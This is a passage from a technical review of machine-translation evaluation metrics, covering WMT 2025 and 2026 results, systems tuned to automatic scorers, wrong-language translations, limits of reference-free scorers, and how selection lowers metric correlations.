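In 2025, Lavie and colleagues extended the evaluation to 16 language pairs. Raters used ESA for 14 of them and MQM for Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean. The organizers picked hard source texts using a model that predicts translation difficulty, and made the segments longer. Each language pair included output from about 20 systems.

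The next table compares scorers that took part in both years. The 2024 figures average three language pairs equally, and the 2025 figures average the 14 pairs with reference translations.

| Scorer | Systems, 2024 | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2024 | Segments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.525 | 0.558 |
| BERTScore | 0.712 | 0.770 | 0.523 | 0.553 |
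| chrF | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.663 | 0.770 | 0.515 | 0.543 |
| Source-only control | 0.511 | 0.509 | 0.515 | 0.193 |

COMET-22 was the same model in both years, but it fell from first to last among the five real scorers. The other four were not trained on human ratings. MetricX-25, a newer learned scorer, had a segment-level agreement of only 0.530. GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level agreement, at 0.849, but its segment-level agreement was only 0.489.

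The segment columns are not comparable between years because raters tied far fewer pairs in 2025. The control scorer's fall from 0.515 to 0.193 shows this change. The order of the scorers within each year is still informative.

The choice of texts may have helped chrF. To save money, the organizers had people rate only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This was sensible, because nearly identical translations are of little use for testing a scorer, but it also favours texts on which chrF can distinguish the translations. The organizers did not test whether this affected the ranking.

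### Systems tuned to the scorers

Lavie and colleagues first ruled out their agreement measure as the cause, since pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same system-level results as SPA. They then looked at the translation systems, whose developers can use a scorer as the reward in training or to pick the best of several candidate translations. Either method improves the translations if the scorer is reasonably accurate, but it also favours translations that the scorer overrates.

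Suppose a candidate's score is its quality q plus the scorer's error e, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. When a system keeps its highest-scoring candidate, the share of the gain in score that reflects better quality is, on average,

var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of eight candidates scores about 2 points above the average candidate but is only about 1 point better. Suppose a rival system doesn't select its output this way, and its translations are 1.5 points better than the first system's average candidate. The rival is half a point better than the first system's selected output, but the scorer rates it half a point worse. A scorer whose errors are unrelated to this one's would rank the two systems correctly.

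Such systems may have been more likely to reach human evaluation because the organizers used automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the automatic ranking could favour systems that select among candidates in this way.

Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned, mostly general language models and public translation services.

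| Scorer | SPA, all systems | SPA, systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B, prompted | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22 and related metrics gained the most, while chrF, BLEU and YiSi-1 barely changed. YiSi-1's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.082 to 0.019, so tuned systems may account for about three quarters of the original lead.

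That estimate is uncertain, because removing systems can change a scorer's agreement for other reasons. For example, Command R7B, a small language model, lost 0.090 even though developers are unlikely to have tuned against it. The COMET family's gains are less likely to be due to chance, since nearly all its members improved. But those members share much of their design and training data, so their results are not fully independent.

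The organizers advise developers not to evaluate a system with a scorer that was used in any way to train it. They ran both checks only at the system level, so neither explains why COMET-22 also fell behind on single translations.

### Translations in the wrong language

Some systems in 2025 wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic. The automatic check that helped select systems for human evaluation had not flagged any major problem with these systems.

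Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first rater gave it an ESA score below 10. They then measured how well each scorer identified these translations when every translation it scored below a threshold was flagged. The table gives F1 as a percentage. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic) with recall (the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged).

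| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| BERTScore | 84 | 51 | 50 |
| YiSi-1 | 79 | 43 | 47 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Source-only control | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic figures look respectable only because catastrophic translations were so common. Flagging every translation gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of catastrophic ones, so

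F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

About 60% of the Arabic translations were in the wrong variety, so flagging every translation would give an F1 of 75%. COMET-22's F1 of 79% is only slightly higher. The researchers also chose each scorer's threshold to give the highest F1 on the test data, so a team that had to set its threshold in advance would probably do worse.

People did not have this advantage in every language. The second rater reached 46% on Icelandic, where GPT-4.1 reached 54%, and only 13% on Russian. Raters agreed well about translations in the wrong language but often disagreed about which other translations were catastrophic.

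COMET-22's input does not name the target language, so only the reference indicates it. A multilingual encoder may also give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different dialects or scripts, which would hide the error. The prompt for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 named the target language, which may have helped them with Serbian.

chrF's result on Serbian doesn't fit this account. Latin letters can't match a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should easily detect translations in the wrong script, but its F1 was only 17%. Perhaps raters gave very low scores to many Serbian translations for other reasons, or accepted some that were in the Latin script.

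The protocol also helped determine which translations counted as complete failures. Raters had to give Modern Standard Arabic a zero, however accurate the translation was. A publisher whose readers all understand Modern Standard Arabic might have accepted the same texts. COMET-22's failure on Arabic therefore required a new target variety, systems that produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, and a rule that gave their output the lowest possible score.

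### Two languages behind the segment-level result

The results for individual language pairs suggest that these failures strongly affected the overall ranking. The table shows segment-level accuracy for seven of the pairs rated with ESA.

| Language pair | YiSi-1 | chrF | BERTScore | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 0.595 | 0.625 | 0.672 | 0.472 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.611 |
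| Czech to German | 0.564 | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| English to Icelandic | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| English to Estonian | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.574 | 0.590 |
| English to Czech | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.481 | 0.517 |
| Average of all 14 pairs | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.539 |

COMET-22 trailed YiSi-1 by 0.123 on Egyptian Arabic and 0.061 on Bhojpuri, but by no more than 0.028 on the other five pairs. Without Arabic and Bhojpuri, YiSi-1's average lead over COMET-22 would shrink from 0.019 to about 0.007, chrF's lead would disappear, and BERTScore would fall slightly behind.

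The surprising segment-level ranking of these four scorers therefore depended mostly on two languages in which systems often wrote the wrong kind of text. This pattern doesn't prove that the wrong language was the cause, since COMET-22 could also judge Bhojpuri poorly for lack of training data, and it doesn't explain MetricX-25's result.

COMET-22's losses were more widespread at the system level, where Arabic and Bhojpuri account for only about a quarter of YiSi-1's lead. YiSi-1 was also ahead by 0.126 on Czech to German and 0.130 on English to Estonian, where nobody reported problems with the wrong language. Tuned systems more plausibly explain those gaps.

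### How far the protocol is to blame

The change from MQM to ESA can't by itself explain why COMET-22 fell behind. Czech to Ukrainian was also rated with ESA, and there COMET-22 beat YiSi-1 both on segments and on systems (0.764 against 0.719).

The 2024 evaluation supports the same conclusion. Freitag and colleagues compared the scorers with MQM ratings for their three main language pairs and with ESA ratings for nine pairs. Most scorers ranked similarly at the system level under both protocols, and learned scorers still did better than overlap measures. Only English to Spanish was in both sets, so the comparison changes languages as well as protocols. But if ESA strongly favoured overlap measures, some sign of it should have appeared among those nine pairs.

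The two MQM pairs of 2025 are too few to show whether the protocol affects scorers' results. No pair had both kinds of rating, so any difference between the MQM and ESA pairs could come from the languages, Korean and Chinese, rather than the protocol. Scorers' results also vary greatly between languages under the same protocol. Across the seven ESA pairs in the table, YiSi-1's lead over COMET-22 has a standard deviation of 0.047. An average over two such pairs would typically be off by 0.047/√2 = 0.033, more than the lead of 0.019.

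Each translation in the ESA pairs received two independent ratings, but these can't isolate the effect of the protocol either, because both raters used ESA. Ranking the scorers against each set of ratings separately would show how much noise in the ratings affects the ranking. The organizers based most of their analysis on the first set because the second arrived late.

The protocol probably matters more for prompted judges, because it affects how often raters score two translations as tied. Suppose a judge gives both translations the same grade in half of all pairs. If raters tie 43% of pairs, as they did under MQM for English to German in 2024, the judge's accuracy can be at most 0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93. If raters tie only 19%, as in 2025, the limit falls to 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69. A regressor with decimal scores doesn't face this limit, because tie calibration can adjust its number of ties to match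 the ratings.

There was a hint of this in 2024, when GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge, ranked much lower against ESA ratings than against MQM ratings. Freitag and colleagues thought the likely reason was that GEMBA-ESA often produces ties, which are common in MQM ratings but not in ESA ratings. But they were comparing rankings of systems, and averages over many segments rarely tie, so their explanation seems to fit single segments better.

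Another judge, GEMBA-v2, provides some support for it. GEMBA-v2 uses GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1, but combines ten judgements, according to the title of the paper that introduced it. In 2025 it did better than GPT-4.1 on segments (0.533 against 0.489) and worse on systems (0.811 against 0.849). An average of ten grades has fewer ties than a single grade, but it also has less random error, so the comparison can't show whether fewer ties or less error made the difference.

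### What a difference in scores is worth

A company that compares two systems also needs to know how large a score difference must be for people to notice it. For each pair of systems, the organizers tested whether the raters' scores differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that estimates the probability of a significant difference in the raters' scores from the difference between a scorer's average scores for the two systems. The table shows the difference in the scorer's averages at which this probability reaches 80%.

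| Scorer | English to German, 2024 | English to Spanish, 2024 | Japanese to Chinese, 2024 | 14 pairs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

COMET-22's threshold hardly changed between languages, protocols and years, while BLEU's varied by a factor of almost eight. COMET-22 became worse at ranking systems, but the meaning of a given difference in its scores did not obviously change. The 2024 thresholds are rough, though. When the organizers left out one system at a time, the precision of BLEU's threshold for Spanish ranged from 0% to 100%. The 2025 analysis also differed from the 2024 one by pooling the languages and using a slightly different significance test.

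The difference between two systems' average scores from a scorer can be statistically significant but still too small to predict a significant difference between their human scores. In 2025, a COMET-22 difference of 0.0041 had an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but predicting a significant difference between the human scores took a difference about four times as large. If a team's new system leads by 0.005, the lead may well be real on COMET-22's scale, but the team has little reason to expect raters to confirm it.

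### New ratings and a new measure in 2026

WMT (2026) announced an evaluation with 21 language pairs and asked teams with limited computing power to prioritize eight. Four of the eight had also appeared in 2025: Czech to German, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic. The references, previously translated from scratch, were now either machine translations that people had corrected or translations that an automatic procedure had generated and selected. A corrected machine translation probably keeps some of the original system's wording, which could raise that system's scores on measures such as chrF.

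The ratings also changed. WMT (2026) describes contrastive ESA as showing a rater three systems' translations of a text at the same time and having the rater apply ESA to each. Seeing the translations together may help raters grade them consistently, but it may also make each translation's grade depend on the other two.

WMT (2026) also introduced a rule for turning the errors found by automatic detectors into scores. It starts from 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. In the earlier concert announcement example, translation A had one major error and translation B had four minor ones. Both would score 90 under this rule, although B was better under MQM and a rater with a slider might prefer A.

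The available results cover the eight priority language pairs. They are figures from the official WMT findings, taken second-hand from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models.

| Scorer | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
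| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The 2026 evaluation only partly reproduced the 2025 result. At the system level, chrF was again ahead of COMET-22, though by less than in 2025. At the segment level, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF and far ahead of BERTScore, but xCOMET was behind chrF. The prompted judges' results changed most. Even the best general models did poorly on segments in 2025, but the two in the table led by more than 0.12 in 2026.

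*Hy-MT3* claims that all evaluators based on language models clearly outperform conventional scorers, but in its own table gemba-poly did worse than COMET-22 and chrF at the segment level and on the average of both levels. The Hunyuan team also has an interest in the comparison, because it ranks its own judge, TransRubric, first. TransRubric uses Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its average was only 0.002 higher than that model's in the official evaluation.

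The judges' improvement on segments is hard to interpret because the measure changed too. DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which compares the sizes of differences and not just their direction. For every two translations of the same text, let Δh be the difference between their human scores and Δm the difference between the scorer's scores. If each pair counts in both directions, so that the differences average zero, the correlation over all texts is

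PDP = Σ Δh Δm / √(Σ Δh² × Σ Δm²)

Small differences contribute little to these sums, so a judge that misses them loses almost nothing. Suppose four translations of one text receive these scores:

| | Scores | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90, 88, 86, 20 | | |
| Judge | 90, 90, 90, 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Regressor | 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The judge scores the one bad translation below the three good ones but ties those three, so it gets only half the pairs right under the old accuracy measure. The regressor puts all four in the right order but scores the bad translation only slightly below the others. Accuracy therefore favors the regressor, while PDP favors the judge. PDP suits a team that wants to avoid serious errors, but accuracy is more informative for a team choosing among several good translations.

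The new measure could therefore have raised the judges' ranking even if they graded exactly as before. It can't fully explain their success, because gemba-poly still did poorly under PDP, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are much newer than the models tested in 2025. Recomputing the 2025 results with PDP would help separate the effect of the measure from that of the newer models, and the organizers have published the necessary data.

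The 2026 figures also do not show how the best learned scorers compare with the new judges, because COMET-22 dates from 2022 and the table in *Hy-MT3* contains no version of MetricX.

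## Scorers without references or human training labels

The team's scorer was trained on overall grades of news texts, so the team might look for one that was never trained on grades and can't reflect the habits of last year's raters. It might also want a scorer that needs no reference, because nobody has translated its medical texts by hand. A scorer can have one of these properties without the other. COMETKiwi needs no reference but was trained on human grades, and BERTScore was not, but it needs a reference.

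Scorers that don't learn from human ratings avoid one source of error. BERTScore and Prism kept most or all of their advantage on biomedical text, while scorers trained on ratings lost about two thirds of theirs. But without ratings, a scorer needs another way to estimate quality, and Ito and colleagues describe the usual ones. Some scorers measure how close the source and the output lie in a shared vector space. Others translate the output back and compare the result with the source, so a mistake in the back-translation can lower the score of a good translation. A scorer for summaries can check whether the summary and the article give the same answers to a set of questions. The simplest scorers compare names and key terms, and would miss an added "not". A team that switches to such a scorer no longer depends on old ratings carrying over, but it still has to compare the scores with human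 judgments to confirm that they track quality.

Human grades can also influence a scorer indirectly. Ito and colleagues note that developers sometimes train a reference-free scorer to predict the scores of a reference-based one. If the reference-based scorer was trained on human grades, the new scorer can reproduce the biases in those grades, even though its developers used no human grades directly.

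Descriptions of training data need a close reading for the same reason. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge trained "without error annotations". It learned from about 60,000 pairs of translations that experts scored under MQM. The model analyses both translations, gives each a score, and earns a reward only if it ranks them as the experts did. The reward is larger when its scores are close to theirs. Remedy-R doesn't need the experts' error marks, but MQM scores are calculated from those marks, so it can still learn how the protocol weighs errors.

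### Every reference-free scorer is also a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that nobody should use reference-free scorers to measure progress. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A translation system assigns a number to every possible output y for an input x, and searches for the output with the highest number.
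2. A reference-free scorer M also assigns a number to y from x alone, so it could act as a translation system with the output ŷ = argmax M(x, y).
3. No system can score higher than ŷ, so the "perfect" system is known in advance.
4. Systems that resemble ŷ tend to score well, and a translation that improves on ŷ scores no higher than ŷ.
5. Developers who pursue a higher score therefore move their systems towards the scorer's own model, which may mean moving away from human-like text.

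A reference-based scorer avoids the second step because it also needs a human translation, which a translation system does not have when it runs.

The first three steps apply to anyone who grades a translation from the source alone, including an infallible bilingual expert, whose top-rated output would be the best translation. So the equivalence is harmless by itself. The argument depends on how far the outputs a scorer rates highest differ from good translations, and how easily developers can find those outputs.

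Deutsch and colleagues studied three scorers. Prism-src uses the log-probability that a translation model assigns to the output given the source. COMET-QE is a reference-free version of COMET trained on human ratings. QuestEval grades summaries by generating questions and comparing the answers. To find high-scoring outputs, they ran Prism-src's own model as a translator and used COMET-QE to pick among candidates from a strong translation system. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most.

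These outputs scored higher than every competing system on the scorer in question. On German to English, COMET-QE gave its selected translations 0.478 and the best WMT system of 2019 0.347. Yet reference-based scorers often rated the same outputs average or worse, and ROUGE-2 placed the QuestEval summaries among the worst in one of two collections. The German word "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. In one example, Prism-src scored a translation in which a man has a powerful cat higher (−0.4) than the human translation, in which he has a hangover (−1.6).

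Prism-src also generally ranked human text low. On German to English, only one system scored below the human translations. QuestEval put nearly all summarization models above the human summaries. The bias was weaker in COMET-QE, and Deutsch and colleagues suggest that its training helped, because the training data included human ratings of human translations. If so, Prism-src was more biased because it was trained without such ratings. Low scores for human text aren't always mistaken, though, since raters in the summarization study by Liu and colleagues also graded the reference summaries below those of all four systems.

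The main weakness of these experiments is that no person rated the optimized outputs. Reference-based scorers can undervalue a good translation with unusual wording, so the outputs may have been better than they appeared.

The evidence that scorers favour systems similar to themselves is also indirect. Deutsch and colleagues used the outputs each scorer rated highest as references and computed every system's BERTScore against them. Across systems, these BERTScores correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE's. But good translations tend to resemble each other, so even an unbiased scorer could produce a high correlation. A better test is whether a scorer ranks similar systems higher than people do. Agrawal and colleagues tested Prism-src this way in 2021 and found that it did not. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists but did not measurably harm the ranking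 in that study.

### Does the argument apply to prompted judges?

Like Prism-src, GPT-4.1 with a grading prompt can score an output from the source alone, and a developer can sample many translations and keep the one with the highest score. But Prism-src must give high scores to whatever its model is likely to write, whereas a prompted judge is instructed to find errors and may detect one that it could have made itself. The 2025 WMT results, from Lavie and colleagues, suggest that this difference matters. None of the scorers in the table uses a reference.

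| Scorer | Trained on human ratings | System level (SPA) | Segment level (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-No-Ref, prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2, prompted | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Yes | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Yes | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT, likelihood | No | 0.466 | 0.464 |
| Output-only control | Yes | 0.572 | 0.494 |
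| Source-only control | Yes | 0.509 | 0.193 |

UvA-MT and GEMBA-v2 both use neither references nor human ratings, yet their system-level results differ by 0.345. Whether a scorer is unsupervised is therefore a poor guide to its validity. UvA-MT agreed with the raters on the order of only 46.8% of system pairs, which is worse than guessing. Its model also took part as a translation system, so it graded its own output. That is probably not the main reason for the poor result, because its SPA fell further, to 0.374, when systems that may have been tuned to scorers were excluded. Its own system was probably among those excluded.

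The prompted judges' high system-level agreement rules out a bias strong enough to dominate the ranking, but a judge could still rank 19 systems correctly and overrate only the one built on its own model. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model judges prefer their own output to equally good output from others. WMT's averages can't confirm that this happens in translation. A study could test for it by having judges from two companies grade both companies' translations, then checking whether each judge rates its own company's output higher, relative to the human ratings, than the other judge does.

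Some evidence supports the warning about optimization. MetricX-25 reached an SPA of 0.727 with references and 0.681 without them. On systems unlikely to have been tuned to scorers, the two versions reached 0.749 and 0.747, so the benefit of the reference almost disappeared. This fits the warning, because a developer can optimize a system directly against a reference-free scorer but not against one that uses a hidden reference. COMET does not show the same pattern, since COMET-22's lead over COMETKiwi-22 grew from 0.183 to 0.219 on those systems, although these two scorers also differ in their encoders.

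Comparing the reference-based and reference-free versions of a scorer can also mislead, because they may differ in more than the reference. TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3, had a segment-level accuracy of 0.549 in its reference-based version and 0.499 in its reference-free version. But the reference-based version also led, by 0.528 to 0.493, on two language pairs that had no references, so the two versions must differ in some other way.

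### Scorers that see only half the material

The two controls in the table are "sentinel" scorers, from 2024 work by Perrella and colleagues. Their developers trained them on past WMT ratings but withheld part of the input. The source-only control can learn that certain texts are hard to translate. The output-only control can also learn to recognize garbled or clumsy language, but without the source it can't detect a mistranslation such as "violinist" for "cellist". If such a scorer does well, the test may be too easy, or it may reward cues that have little to do with accuracy.

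COMETKiwi-22 receives both the source and the output, but it scored slightly lower on single translations than the output-only control (0.484 against 0.494). The gap was larger for untuned systems, with an SPA of 0.551 for COMETKiwi-22 and 0.684 for the control. This doesn't show that COMETKiwi-22 ignores the source, because the control uses a different encoder and was trained on more recent ratings. GPT-4.1 also scored below the control on single translations, though ties may have lowered its result. At the system level it scored 0.277 above the control, which would be hard to explain if it had not compared the translations with their sources.

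Beating the control also doesn't prove that a scorer checks the meaning. Suppose the better translation is more fluent in 70 of 100 pairs, and clumsier but more accurate in the other 30.

| | Right when the better one is more fluent (70 pairs) | Right when the better one is clumsier (30 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of fluency | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Scorer A | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Scorer B | 50 | 22 | 72 |

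A and B both judge two more pairs correctly than the perfect judge of fluency, but only B reliably recognizes accuracy. A team should therefore examine the pairs that an output-only control gets wrong, because fluency can't lead a scorer to the right answer on those pairs. The team can also test a scorer without human ratings by replacing each source with an unrelated text. If the scores hardly fall, the scorer makes little use of the source.

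### When the reference is poor

A scorer that relies on a bad reference can give wrong scores. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In five pairs, people ranked the reference translation above every system. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese, and Czech to German), people ranked it in the middle or lower.

| Scorer | Change in SPA from good to poor references |
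|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.163 |
| chrF | −0.152 |
| BLEU | −0.151 |
| COMET-22 | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | +0.178 |
| Command R7B, prompted | +0.201 |

Scorers based on word overlap or embedding similarity lost about 0.15. COMET-22 lost much less, possibly because it also uses the source. The ten scorers that gained the most were all reference-free.

The judges don't use the references, so the references can't explain these gains. The languages are a more likely cause, since small language models probably handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Icelandic or Estonian. But if the languages can raise one scorer's agreement by 0.2, they could also explain part of another's loss. The comparison is consistent with poor references harming surface measures, but it can't show how much.

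A cleaner test scores the same translations against two references. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues ran one in *In the Blind* (2026). They had built the automatic references for WMT's 2026 evaluation by having scorers choose among machine translations. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, people gave the machine-made references 78.0 and the human ones 83.7. When the researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones.

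For chrF, references that were nearly six points worse therefore did not measurably harm the overall ranking, though they may have distorted the position of one system. Across all 16 language pairs, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF against the machine-made references, 23% of which it had produced, but ranked eighth in the human evaluation. This is the favouritism that Deutsch and colleagues describe, but here it enters a reference-based scorer through the choice of reference.

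### Letting scorers choose the translations

Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents, using up to 26 combinations of model and prompt for each. MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL scored the candidates without references. The first selection method combined the rankings of MetricX and CometKiwi. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task required Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

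The researchers fixed this with a penalty. For each candidate, let x be its MetricX score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of x over all candidates for that document. If the identifier finds the wrong language with confidence p, the selection score is

F = (x − μ)/σ − 3p

and without such a finding the last term is zero. In one film transcript, μ was −8.42 and σ was 8.21. A Russian candidate with a MetricX error score of 1.65 was the best of the pool on all three scorers. Its F would have been 0.82, but the penalty lowered it to −2.18. A Kazakh candidate with an error score of 2.58 won instead, with an F of 0.71. No reweighting of the three scorers could have corrected this choice, because all three made the same mistake. The penalty removed every flagged document.

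Kanojia and colleagues chose MetricX after testing the three scorers on 25,824 candidates with human ratings from 2025. MetricX matched the human ranking of systems best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.17 and 0.12 for the other two, but it ordered only 58.3% of individual pairs correctly. The final method relied on MetricX and used other signals mainly to break near-ties.

The choice of scorer did not transfer well to 2026. On 4,912 segments where the method had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, people gave these translations an average of 81.4, at most 2.1 points below each of six strong systems on the same segments. On 2,541 segments where it had kept a translation by a smaller open model, the average was 65.2, 14 to 17 points below those systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second, so the second group was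 not harder to translate.

MetricX rated TranslateGemma, an open translation model, best of the seven models over all candidates. People rated the selected TranslateGemma texts 54.1 on average and the selected GPT-5.5 texts 79.0. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some candidate systems on the same family of scorers, which could explain such a result, but the paper does not test this.

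### How selection lowers the correlation

On the selected translations, the scorers correlated weakly with human scores at the document level. The correlations on text-only documents were 0.07 for MetricX and 0.19 for CometKiwi. Over all documents, MetricX's correlation was −0.12.

Part of this weakness is a product of the selection. Before selection, the pool contains broken translations as well as good ones, and a scorer gets credit for telling them apart. Afterwards, nearly every remaining text has a good score. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of a scorer's scores to a fraction u of its former value, and the relation between scores and quality is linear with an even scatter, a correlation of r becomes

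r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

If candidates' scores are independent and normally distributed, choosing the best of 26 roughly halves their standard deviation. A correlation of 0.70 then falls to 0.44, even though the scorer is as accurate as before.

On the 2025 data, the scorers' correlations with human scores for single texts ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 across language pairs. With u = 0.5, the formula converts this range to 0.09–0.31. The 2026 correlations on text-only documents are close to the converted range. This calculation is rough because real candidates are not independent, but it suggests that the correlations could be this low even if the scorers did not become much worse.

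The negative correlation for MetricX probably comes instead from pooling spoken documents with news. Pooling can produce a negative correlation even if the scorer ranks translations correctly within each kind of text. Spoken documents had the best average error score under MetricX (about 2, compared with almost 9 for news) but the lowest human scores (63, compared with 83). MetricX scored short utterances from a transcript, while people judged the translations against the video.

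Selection also distorts comparisons between models. HY-MT, another open translation model, had an average error score of 5.40 over all its candidates but 2.60 over those that won, because it won only when its score was unusually low. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.06 over all its candidates and 5.12 over its winners. Judged by the winners alone, HY-MT appears much better than GPT-5.5 on MetricX, although GPT-5.5 scored slightly better over all candidates.

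A weak correlation among selected texts is therefore poor evidence that a scorer chose badly, because a scorer that removed every broken candidate might show the same correlation. The comparison with other systems on identical segments is much better evidence. To test its scorer, a team should also have people rate some of the rejected translations.

### Validation on deliberately damaged text

Some researchers also try to test scorers without human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. A good scorer should give lower scores as the damage increases. The researchers ranked 28 variants of seven scorers by how well each variant's scores followed the damage levels, and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. The table shows the Spearman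 correlation between the two rankings for two of the models that rewrote the texts.

| Human ratings | Llama 4 Scout, with examples in the prompt | Qwen 3 30B, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions in Czech | 0.895 | 0.956 |
| Reading comprehension in English | 0.302 | 0.872 |
| News summaries | 0.473 | 0.675 |
| Czech-to-Ukrainian translation | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| English-to-Czech translation | 0.276 | 0.286 |
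| English-to-Icelandic translation | 0.299 | 0.269 |

The method worked well for answers in Czech, and rewording the instructions five times hardly changed that result. The high figures for Ukrainian are less impressive, because ROUGE's standard software discards most Cyrillic characters. Any test would rank those variants low, so the two rankings agree. Eigler and colleagues attribute the weak result for Czech translation to systems that are too similar in quality, and they expected languages with fewer resources to be easier. Results for Icelandic were no better, so this explanation seems incomplete.

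High agreement between rankings can also hide a serious error about one scorer. On English versions of the Czech questions, a reference-free COMET had a correlation of 0.013 with human ratings, the lowest of the 28 variants. On text damaged by Llama 3.3, prompted without examples, its correlation with the damage levels was 0.374, the highest. The two rankings still correlated at 0.621. COMET was built for translations, so a team had little reason to use it on answers, but it would have looked like the best choice on the damaged text alone.

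The method tests only the kinds of damage its designers describe, and it depends on a language model to introduce that damage correctly in the language being tested. Damaged references also can't show whether a scorer overrates machine-like text, favours systems tuned to that scorer, or can choose between two competent translations. No single synthetic ranking can match every human protocol. In the summarization study by Liu and colleagues, the best scorer under one protocol was the worst under another, so a ranking that closely matched the first would have to differ from the second.

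With a more modest aim, Tan and colleagues stress-tested Remedy-R on extreme cases: empty translations, translations of an empty source, untranslated copies of the source, fluent text in the wrong language, mixtures of languages, and text unrelated to the source. The right verdict is obvious in each case, so the test needs no raters. Several cases target known weaknesses. For example, a scorer that only measures how similar the source and output are in meaning would likely give an untranslated copy a perfect score.

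Tan and colleagues report that Remedy-R is highly robust on these tests. A scorer that fails them is unsafe to use without other checks, but passing them is weaker evidence that a scorer is safe, because it can penalize wrong-language text in most cases and still fail to do so in others. In 2025, COMETKiwi-22 detected catastrophic translations into Bhojpuri and Serbian better than COMET-22 did, with F1 scores of 58% and 55%. But in 2026, a larger version of COMETKiwi helped to choose Russian text for Kazakh readers. When a scorer picks the best of 26 candidates, a single fluent translation in the wrong language is enough to cause a failure if the scorer overrates it.

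## Testing and correcting a scorer in a new setting with few human labels

A scorer's agreement with people varies with the texts, the systems and the protocol, so the team cannot tell from published results how well its scorer will grade this year's medical translations. It needs its own human labels, even if it retrains the scorer on medical texts or uses one with a tag for the new protocol. Expert ratings are expensive, so the team needs to know how much it can learn from a few dozen.

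### Designing the check

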